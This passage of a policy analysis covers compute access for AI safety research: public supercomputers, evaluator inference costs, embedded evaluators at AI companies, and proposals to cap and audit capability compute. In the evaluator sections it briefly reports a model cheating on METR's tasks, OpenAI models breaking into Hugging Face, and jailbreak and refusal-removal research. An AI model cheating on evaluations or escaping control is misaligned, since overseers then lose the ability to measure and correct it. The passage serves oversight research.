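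NAIRR projects shared those computers with other users. CSET estimated that the pilot had allocated 3.2 yottaFLOPs, or 3.2 million billion billion calculations. Together the machines could perform 3.77 billion billion calculations a second, so the allocation was less than ten days of their full output. It equals about 1.2 million H100-hours for all the projects combined, slightly more than Britain offers a single start-up.

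Donors matter a great deal to NAIRR. *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) reports that Voltage Park, a company that rents out GPUs, pledged a million H100-hours to the pilot. That equals over four fifths of the total CSET had counted in the early allocations.

The NAIRR Pilot continued past its original two years and was still inviting applications in 2026. Its slides from that year list priority themes, including security and trust, scientific automation and open-source AI tools. Projects outside these themes "may secondarily be considered". Applying takes some skill, and NSF helps pay for training in how to do it. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) covers the available machines, the eligibility rules and sample projects for newcomers.

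Public GPUs can be scarce even when other public computing is not. In 2025, Canada's national competition received 702 projects and awarded, on average, 84 percent of the computing requested overall but only 31 percent of the GPU time, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025). The Alliance had raised the minimum size of a request the year before, mainly to reduce the number of applications. When a public programme reports that it met most of the demand, the figure may not include GPUs.

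### How small the public machines are

The table roughly compares the public computers with those of the companies in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses. It counts each GH200, each of Dawn's Intel chips and each GPU that Anthropic rents from SpaceX as one H100. This probably understates the SpaceX site's computing power if it includes newer chips.

| System | Approximate size in H100-equivalents |
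|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, all systems in its early phase | 5,000 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 |
| AIRR in 2030, at twenty times its 2025 size | 130,000 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 1, which Anthropic rented in May 2026 | 220,000 |
| OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 | 1,700,000 |

Isambard-AI is one-fortieth the size of one site that Anthropic rents, and Anthropic has many others. Even if Britain meets its 2030 target, AIRR will be little more than half the size that site was in 2026.

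A comparison by rental price gives a similar result. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour for an H100, a full year of Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public machine, would rent for about $112 million. Anthropic's safety research alone probably used between $300 million and $440 million of compute in the third quarter, more than Isambard-AI could supply to every field of science in two years.

A national machine of this size can still be worth having. The size of a researcher's award affects their work more than the size of the whole machine, and moving from four GPUs to 64 makes new experiments possible. But no realistic public programme would let academics train models as large as the AI companies' latest.

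### What a shortage does to a public machine

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of renting an H100 rose by 38 percent. Isambard-AI still had 5,448 chips after the rise, and a Gateway award was still free, so researchers who already had access were unaffected. A company with the same chips might have rented them to the highest bidder, but a university running a national facility has little freedom to do so.

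Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the worldwide ranking of supercomputers in the year to November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th, as newer machines overtook them. Older chips can also sit idle while newer ones are scarce. On Bede, a computer shared by eight universities in northern England, researchers request more time on the recent Grace-Hopper chips than is available, while the older V100s have time to spare, according to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026). The university recommends the V100s to its staff as still capable, but a safety group that wants to study a large, recent model would probably still queue for the newer chips.

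Bede also shows how researchers can lose access to a working machine if their institutions don't help pay for its electricity, repairs and staff. Its funding ended in July 2026, and six of the eight universities agreed to pay for another year. Manchester's share rose from an eighth to a sixth, and external users lost their allocation entirely.

A shortage hurts a public programme most when it has to buy its next machine. One example is Edinburgh's supercomputer, already the subject of a long argument between the Labour government and its Conservative predecessor over whether the money for it ever existed. EPCC (2026), the Edinburgh centre that will host the machine, was still in procurement in the autumn and expected to open the service in early 2028. If the forecasts for memory are right, it will be buying during the worst of the shortage. The budget is capped at £750 million, so a 50 percent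 rise in hardware prices would mean a machine a third smaller, or a later one.

AIRR's expansion has the same weakness on a larger scale. The first stage bought about 6,500 chips for £250 million, or roughly £39,000 a chip including all other costs. At that price, another £1 billion buys 26,000 chips. Twentyfold growth requires the equivalent of 123,000 chips beyond the first 6,500, so each pound has to buy almost five times as much computing as it did in the first stage. If computing per pound rose 30 percent a year for six years, that would be just about enough, but expensive memory makes such gains harder to achieve. The government has set both a budget in pounds and a target in computing power, and a long shortage would probably force it to miss one of them.

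It has also chosen to rent some of AIRR's future capacity. The 2025 plan for AIRR includes buying cloud computing to supplement the supercomputers, according to the trade association techUK. Renting is quicker than building and can give researchers newer chips, but it exposes the rented part of AIRR to market prices. The Bristol machine protects its users from those prices.

Donated compute is less secure still. Voltage Park has promised a million H100-hours, which it could have rented out for $1.7 million at the October 2025 price or $2.35 million five months later. The company might keep that promise and then decline to make another. Donors can give most easily when they have unsold servers, as some did in late November 2026, but that is also when researchers can rent chips more cheaply. NAIRR therefore risks having the least to offer when academics need it most, though the computers that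 federal agencies contribute should soften the effect.

### Whether to reserve time for safety research

The University of Cambridge's announcement of Dawn, *Cambridge, Intel and Dell join forces on UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, said that AIRR would support work on the "potential and safe use" of AI. None of the three routes in AIRR's 2026 guidance reserves hours for that work, and neither do the four tiers of ACCESS. The NAIRR pilot comes closest because it gives preference to projects on security and trust, but that is one of several themes, and the preference does not guarantee a set amount of computing time.

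Safety researchers do get time on Isambard-AI, but they compete for it with researchers in other fields, and the rules increasingly favour subjects that ministers have chosen. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* lists the safety and security of future AI systems among the computer's uses, alongside air pollution, heart disease and language models for Welsh and Cornish. The one-week call in 2025 covered fundamental AI research, biosciences, new materials, and defence and national security. An alignment project might have qualified as fundamental research, but applicants would have had to present it that way. TechUK reports that the government plans to direct more of AIRR's time towards national priorities.

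Reserving time for safety research would not be unusual, since about 5 percent of Isambard-AI is already set aside for the University of Bristol's own researchers, according to TechInformed's *Isambard supercomputer drives real world use case*. The same share for safety would be 272 chips, or about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 170 groups to run the 14,000-GPU-hour experiment on weapons texts that Gateway can't accommodate. Those hours would cost around $5.6 million at March's rental price, an amount Anthropic's safety researchers spend in less than two days.

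The main argument for a reserve is that safety research has no obvious advocate when projects compete for public compute. A start-up can promise jobs and a medical team can promise treatments, but a safety group may only be able to promise to check whether a company's claim is true. This work is a natural use of public money because the companies have an interest in the answer. A reserve would also keep start-ups with million-hour awards from crowding out safety projects as AIRR fills up.

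However, London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity in its first stage, and a reserve for safety research does not help groups that can already get the computing time they request. If too few good safety projects applied, the reserved chips would sit idle while researchers in other fields, such as cancer, waited. Managers would also have to decide what counts as safety, which OpenAI never publicly settled, and applicants in neighbouring fields would soon start describing their work as safety research. Other fields could also object that the reserve is unfair. Climate scientists, for example, also do work that no company will pay for, and could reasonably ask for 5 percent of their own.

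Idle chips are the easiest problem to solve, because the scheduler could release unused hours to everyone else each week. The doubt about need is more serious, but it is based on a period before the start-ups arrived, and even then safety groups with large experiments had few ways to apply. For them, the 10,000-hour limit may be a bigger obstacle than competition from other fields. A year-round route for academic projects of between 10,000 and 50,000 hours would help them without requiring a definition of safety. If the machines fill up as London Economics expects, raising the limit will help less, and the case for a reserve will be stronger.

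## Compute and model access for independent evaluators and non-profit safety researchers

To test a closed model, researchers outside the AI companies need permission to use it and a budget for inference. They need chips of their own if they want to work on the parameters of an open-weight model.

A chip shortage mostly affects evaluators' access to chips and inference. It raises the price of renting chips, and it may also make inference more expensive or lead a developer to tighten its rate limits, which cap how much each user can request from a model per minute. Permission to access a model depends mainly on secrecy, security and trust, though a lack of capacity can also play a part, as Tunguz suggested about Anthropic's limits on its newest model.

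### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, gives safety researchers free access to GPUs. Its cluster has 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs and a team that helps researchers use them. CAIS reserves the cluster for research on machine-learning safety, but will consider other subjects if applicants can show that those subjects matter for safety.

Access to the CAIS cluster is hard to get. By 2025 CAIS was accepting new outside users only if they already had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and these researchers could request access by email. CAIS said on an application form for the cluster that capacity was limited and that the form was mainly for professors, and at one point it stopped taking applications. Relying on Schmidt Sciences saves CAIS from judging every proposal itself, but a researcher who doesn't win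 the grant gets neither the funding nor access to the cluster.

The CAIS cluster has supported dozens of papers. In one, researchers automatically generated prompts that made GPT-4 and other models ignore their safety training. They developed the attack on open models, whose parameters they could inspect, and it also worked on closed ones. A group with its own chips can therefore sometimes find weaknesses in a model without special permission to study it. Another team spent a few hundred dollars retraining Meta's Llama 2 until it refused fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests. Other users built a lie detector that works by asking a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie, and a test of whether models deceive people or seek power. CAIS also lists work on detecting malware in Android apps, which many people would call computer security rather than AI safety.

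The A100 is at least two generations old, and the whole cluster has only as much computing power as about 120 H100s, or one forty-fifth of Isambard-AI. Running constantly for a year, it would supply just over a million H100-hours, roughly what Britain's Sovereign AI fund offers a single start-up. Renting that much computing power at the March 2026 price would cost about $2.5 million.

Old chips are still useful for studying trained models. Each of the cluster's A100s has 80 gigabytes of memory, and fast connections link the servers, so the cluster can hold open models that are too large for many university machines. If 16 groups shared the cluster equally, each would have 16 GPUs, four times as many as the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey.

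### Where evaluators get models and inference

METR is a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their agents. In its account of its funding, METR says it relies mainly on donations, has taken no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies whose models it tests. Developers charge for inference by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

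A theft in March 2026 gives an idea of how much free inference METR can use. Attackers stole a digital key to one of its accounts and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 in credits that a developer had granted for free. METR (2026) explained that its staff were slow to notice because their own tests use huge numbers of tokens. METR was not paying for the tokens, so cost did not limit its use, and at the time it could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

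Usage at that rate would cost more than $10 million a year. Most non-profits could not afford this, but METR probably could for a while, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

Evaluators need the developer's permission as well as funding to test an unreleased model. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it access to the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw written reasoning. METR accessed all of these over the internet on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI provided both permission and inference. METR signed a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report (METR, 2026). METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the test as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right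 to block conclusions that depended on secret information.

Evaluators can often test a released model without the developer's help. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no involvement from either. But it would have needed the developer's help to get a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, and safeguards can hide a model's capabilities.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that can draw on public money, and it helps fund METR. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the institute recently ran agents for millions of steps to study how extra inference compute affects them. Public money and national machines such as Isambard-AI can provide compute, but only a developer can provide access to an unreleased model.

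### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company for weeks or months and use some of the same systems as its researchers. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, makes the case for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss weaknesses in the company's procedures, such as running models without monitoring.

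In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft called for embedded evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed these calls. The signatories asked for evaluators to have the same access as a company's own highly privileged staff, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

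Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced arrangements with named evaluators. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

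METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. It gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, and it lists compute among the subjects too commercially sensitive to publish in full. Embedded evaluators may therefore see how the company divides its chips but not be free to tell anyone, a problem that auditors of compute use would also face.

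OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests.

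Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the programme falls well short of it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

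The terms also cover compute. OpenAI will pay for the compute Transluce uses, and in the passages Mowshowitz quotes, it promises Apollo Research "the tools and compute needed" for independent tests. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the resources it has agreed with OpenAI. Embedded evaluators therefore don't have to pay for inference, but they depend on the company's internal budget, as the Superalignment team did. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that embedded evaluations might achieve little if companies gave evaluators too few resources.

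Evaluators can speak publicly about what they were refused, an advantage the Superalignment team lacked. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

### The cost of one evaluation

The inference bill for an evaluation comes from a simple multiplication:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

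*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on nine models, using nine sets of tasks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The agents made 21,730 attempts and used about 2.5 billion tokens, at a total cost of about $40,000. An average attempt took about 115,000 tokens and cost about $1.84, or about $16 per million tokens.

Prices varied widely around that average. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 for every million tokens it read and $0.40 for every million it wrote. With Claude Opus 4.1, the same amounts of text cost $15 and $75.

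The table applies the averages to an invented evaluation with 100 tasks:

| Evaluation | Attempts per task | Tokens per attempt | Cost at $16 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, tried once | 1 | 115,000 | $184 |
| Short tasks, tried eight times | 8 | 115,000 | $1,472 |
| Tasks that take ten times as many tokens | 8 | 1,150,000 | $14,720 |

Evaluators need to repeat runs because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Statistically credible results cost at least eight times as much as a single run, according to daily.dev's summary of the Hugging Face article. One run is often not enough to tell two agents apart. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan, 2026) reanalysed Holistic Agent Leaderboard data for the agents that offered the best accuracy for their price. In 27 of 35 cases, the data could not show whether the next more expensive agent was really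 more accurate.

The cost of running an agent can grow faster than the length of its task. A model keeps no memory between calls, so at each step the agent's software typically sends it the whole record of the work so far. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record. Over ten steps the model reads 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, and so on up to 20,000, for a total of 110,000. Over 100 steps it reads 10.1 million tokens, which is 92 times as much text for a task ten times as long. At Claude Opus 4.1's price, the cost of reading rises from $1.65 to about $150 per attempt.

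Real bills rise more slowly, because developers discount text that a model has recently processed and agents can shorten their records, but they can still be large. Hugging Face reports that running one leading model once through GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and reasoning, costs $2,829 before such discounts. That is unusually expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight sets of tasks at about $800. The software around the model also affects the cost, and Hugging Face reports a 33-fold difference between agent set-ups on identical tasks.

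Evaluators have to use increasingly long tasks because they can't find the limits of new models with a test that all of them pass. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take people weeks.

Srinivasan tested a way to save money when choosing between agents, called successive halving. It tries every agent on a few tasks, drops the weaker half and spends the remaining budget on the others. On a well-known set of programming tasks, it met the study's target for choosing an agent at 6.6 percent of the cost of running every agent on every task, assuming the evaluator knew each task's cost in advance. The method works well for choosing between products, but a safety evaluator often has to find out whether one particular model can do something dangerous, and can't drop that model or skip the long, difficult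 tasks where the danger would appear.

### Why falling prices help less with new models

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, the most expensive evaluation in the table would drop from $14,720 to about $1,130 after one year and $87 after two.

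The cost of reaching a given score falls largely because developers release cheaper models that match older, more expensive ones. A company that wants a working product can switch to the cheaper model, but an evaluator testing GPT-5.6 Sol has to run that model at its current price. Most of the saving is therefore unavailable to people testing the newest models. A result that arrives a year later is too late to affect the model's release. The newest models also need the longest tests.

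Waiting for prices to fall can also make test results arrive too late. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimates that the price of a given AI ability falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and notes that many more people can use an ability once it is cheap. Society therefore needs test results for a dangerous ability while it is still expensive, and Cottier estimates that thorough evaluation at that stage costs millions of dollars a year.

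Other safety work gains much more from falling prices. Researchers can use cheap models to read records of other models' behaviour, or repeat last year's experiments with more attempts. Behaviour that once appeared only in the largest models may also appear in open models that fit on a university's four GPUs.

### Whether evaluators lose compute first

Evaluators who rely on free tokens bring in no revenue, so in a shortage a developer could tighten their rate limits or let their credits run out to make room for paying customers. METR has said that it is used to "weird rate limit and API errors" when it tests unreleased models at scale, although many of these errors have nothing to do with high usage. An evaluator might also soften a report for fear of losing future credits. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings, but a company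 can decline to renew free credits without giving a reason.

There is little sign that developers have cut evaluators' compute so far. Even during the shortage of early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between mid-February and mid-March, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The $600,000 of credits stolen in the same season was only about 0.01 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter, so a developer would gain very little capacity by cutting METR off. The saving could matter more before a release, if a new model runs on only a few servers that evaluators share with the company's staff.

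Developers also have reasons to keep outside tests going. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it needs outsiders who can examine the evidence and report on it. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These reasons probably protect METR well, because developers value its approval, but they do less for a little-known non-profit or a persistent critic. A company could also keep such a pledge by allowing only a short, shallow test. A law that specified the access and compute a developer had to provide would protect evaluators better.

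A lack of compute did not cause the best-documented problems with outside tests in 2026. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. More inference might have narrowed the ranges slightly, but METR mainly needed tasks that the model could not cheat on.

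Time is a more common constraint. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI, and METR's assessment of four companies covered one month. Kapoor and colleagues found that one set of agent tasks could take weeks to run in sequence, so public rankings often left out the latest models. Their software cuts this to hours by running hundreds of tests at once. An evaluator can do that with a closed model only if the developer's rate limits allow that many simultaneous requests. A tighter limit could prevent a team with a fixed deadline from finishing its evaluation, even if its tokens were free.

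Safety researchers without a relationship with a developer are more exposed to compute scarcity. They pay the public price for inference or rent chips on the open market, and the CAIS compute cluster has little capacity for them. A company that cut off METR would have to explain itself to the press and perhaps to the Senate, but outsiders are unlikely to hear about it when a small non-profit drops an experiment it can no longer afford.

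## Proposals to reserve compute for safety and to verify the allocation

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent AI researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan cites the article among earlier attempts to reserve resources for safety. Because the proposal covers budgets rather than compute, a company could count salaries towards the third. It could also count work on ethical use that has little to do with controlling advanced AI.

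Giving safety a third of research compute would require a more than fivefold increase at Anthropic, where safety work took about 6 percent in the week the company reported. At a company that uses 60 percent of its compute for research, a third of that is 20 percent of its total compute, which is what many people thought OpenAI had promised in 2023. OpenAI's pledge ran into trouble partly because nobody had settled what the 20 percent meant and outsiders could not check it. A commitment that specifies only a fraction has the same two weaknesses, and a group of forecasters tried to fix both in the second half of 2026.

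### From minimum shares to public accounts

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* came out in August 2026. A week earlier, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

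One of the AI Futures Project's proposals for slowing AI development would have the government require each leading company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. A company could meet the safety minimum partly by donating compute to non-profits. Even a small share of a company's compute would be large for a non-profit. One percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 equals about 17,000 H100s, or about 140 times the Center for AI Safety's cluster.

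Such a rule needs reliable records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes that companies start by regularly reporting how they use their compute and letting outside auditors check the reports. These disclosures are usually called VCAD for short. Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI needs these records, including plans that never mention compute. For example, if a government made companies wait some months before using a new model in their own research, auditors would have to know what all of a company's computers were doing to confirm that it was waiting.

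Lifland also thinks it is a mistake to restrict only large training runs, because researchers would keep finding better methods between approved runs. Progress could then jump suddenly when the next run used the accumulated discoveries. Lifland therefore favours limits on research compute as a whole.

A week later Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how VCAD could work in practice. An invented company that trains a test model on 1,000 chips for 100 hours would go through four steps:

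1. **Log the work.** The company's software records 100,000 GPU-hours in a database, with the person responsible, the type of chip, the dates, and the code and data. For inference it also records which model ran and whether the results later went into training.
2. **Classify it.** The company converts the hours into a common unit. If the chips are two and a half times as fast as an H100, the job counts as 250,000 H100-hours. AI classifiers and staff then decide whether the job was capability research. The company also estimates how much of its hardware stood idle.
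3. **Publish the shares.** The company adds up all its jobs and reports what percentage of its compute went to each use.
4. **Have an auditor check the report.** An outside firm verifies the figures.

Without the conversion in the second step, the report would overstate the compute of a team with old chips, such as OpenAI's Superalignment team.

On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a report every two weeks. Each report would explain the company's methods, list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen research projects that the company had classified as something other than capability work, with bigger projects more likely to be chosen. Outside researchers could then judge whether the classifications were reasonable.

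Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements can be punished. They would start with the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, a California law, and move to financial filings as soon as possible. Having to sign a financial filing gives an executive a personal reason to make sure the figures are right, which publishing a blog post does not.

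### The example disclosure and the cap

Larsen and Dean illustrate the idea with two versions of an imaginary company's disclosure. In the second, the company has moved compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Example disclosure | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
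| Automated checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capability total, which falls from 66 to 20 percent. (The 1 percent in the second column is the difference between that total and the 19 percent for research.)

Of the 46 percentage points of compute taken from capability work, 32 go to customers, 7 to misuse checks and 7 to other research. Every use except capability work and idle time grows to about 2.7 times its former size. The plan therefore limits capability research but reserves nothing for safety, whereas the August proposal had a separate safety minimum of 25 percent.

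Safety researchers could still gain a lot. In the example disclosure, "other research" makes up about 6 percent of all research compute, close to Anthropic's figure for July. After the reallocation it makes up 37 percent, slightly more than the third that Bengio and his colleagues wanted. The 37 percent is an upper limit on safety's share, because "other research" can include work unrelated to safety.

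Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the very fast progress that might follow once AI systems do most of the work of building better ones. This cap is stricter than the 20 percent cap in their illustration. They favour a slowdown, and say they published quickly and are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use that time to prepare something more durable.

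### Telling safety research from capability research

These proposals depend on how safety research is defined, because much research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes models both safer and more capable. *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of an AI safety textbook, warns that safety researchers may unintentionally speed up AI progress. It advises them to look for projects that improve safety more than general capabilities.

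Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that they can't give a precise definition and that there are many borderline cases, but say the exact line matters little so long as work outside the category can't do much to advance capability.

That makes sense for a cap, which would achieve little if companies could exempt every project with some safety benefit. But a safety team whose work also improves the product would have to compete with the company's next big model for a share of the 15 percent. Managers might then drop the mixed project, or ask the team to study something less useful that clearly falls outside the cap. Companies would also have to report lower safety figures than they do now. Anthropic used its own labels to calculate its 6 percent, and some of that work might count as capability research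 under the stricter definition.

In August, the AI Futures Project had instead proposed that companies publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety compute. It expected most research to mix safety and capabilities, and doubted that a regulator could separate the two, because companies know far more about their own work than a regulator does. Under the proposal, a company that used its safety compute to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. Auditors would only need to check that the company had published the work.

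If a company has to publish the code for its safety experiments, it may keep its best methods and newest systems out of them, and researchers would then learn less about the models that worry them most. The AI Futures Project suggested allowing some secrets, such as a model's design, and starting with a minimum safety share of about 5 percent of compute, which is small enough that it would do little harm if a company in effect spent the whole share on capability research. The government could raise the minimum to 25 percent once the arrangement seemed to work.

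Auditors must also account for all of a company's compute. Lifland divides their job into checking that the compute they can see is used as the company claims and that there is no other compute. Any such scheme is most vulnerable to a company misclassifying its compute or leaving it out of the report. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have a strong incentive to evade it, but argue that additional measures could keep the error to around 6 percent.

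This figure comes from an argument rather than a trial audit. If it is right, and means 6 percent of all the company's compute, an auditor could easily tell a company that uses 66 percent for capability work from one that uses 20 percent, but could not tell whether safety research had received 4 percent or almost nothing. Anthropic's safety research probably gets between 3 and 4.5 percent, which is less than the margin of error. VCAD would therefore be much better at enforcing a cap on capability research than at protecting a small safety team's compute.

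### Whether a company would accept a cap alone

A company that capped its own capability research would expect to fall behind competitors that did not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all might prefer that everyone slow down. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman, who usually argues for faster progress, said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

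In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less" because it would change who is in the lead without starting the wider discussion that is needed. It added that a meaningful pause would have to include well-resourced developers in several countries, and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

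Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to stop development if its models outpaced its safety measures. The blog Live in the Future reports that the company replaced this commitment with non-binding public goals on 24 February 2026. The title of AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* gives competition as the reason, which is what the prisoner's dilemma would predict.

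The company has since moved partway back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities and use the time for safety work. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weaker models of the time, but wrote that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting embedded evaluators, but Amodei left limits on the pace of progress to agreements between companies and governments. He noted that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

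In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei described a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but repeated that companies must slow down. He asked for legislation with speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement. He also wrote that Anthropic had taken its first voluntary steps towards following such rules.

Critics doubt that Anthropic should have so much say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would suit the leader best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the company's broader strategy of staying ahead so that others copy its safety practices.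 He thinks the strategy also encourages competitors to race, and that Anthropic's own practices are still far from adequate.

The objection that nobody will move first is strong, but it applies less to disclosure than to a cap. A company can publish its compute shares without slowing down, as Anthropic did for one week in July. Larsen and Dean hope that verified reports would let competitors trust a company that says it is slowing down. Such reports would also make Anthropic's conditional promise easier to test. If OpenAI and Google published audited figures showing that they had cut capability research to 15 percent of compute, Anthropic would have to follow or explain why not.

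A cap might also cost companies less at first than they fear. In the illustration, the compute that serves customers grows to about two and a half times its former size. As long as demand exceeds supply, as Anthropic says it generally has, the extra capacity should bring in a lot of money. The company would give up its future position in the race rather than this year's revenue, though a company that expects to win may still consider that too much to give up.

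Governments could remove the problem, at least within one country, by imposing the same cap on everyone. The AI Futures Project argues that an American limit would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. The think tank IFP proposes a milder rule that would take effect only if automated AI research passed a set level of danger. The government would then give companies incentives to move resources from that research into serving customers or making AI research safer.

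Governments have not yet gone as far as these proposals. Gan points out that the White House accord of September 2026 does not set aside any compute for safety research.

### A model of who should give up the compute

If safety research is to get more compute, somebody else has to get less. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a mathematical model to work out whether customers or capability researchers should give it up. It divides a company's compute into three shares:

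x + s + i = 1

In the equation, x is the share of compute for capability research, s the share for safety research, and i the share for inference, or serving customers. The shares add up to 100 percent because the company uses each chip for exactly one purpose, so safety's share can grow only if one of the others shrinks. The starting shares are 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for inference.

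The model covers the period from when AI can do all of a company's programming until it outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. This takes 18 months at the starting shares of compute. The company's total compute doubles every six months, so a constant share is a growing amount. Catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control over AI, and the danger grows as AI becomes more capable. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger.

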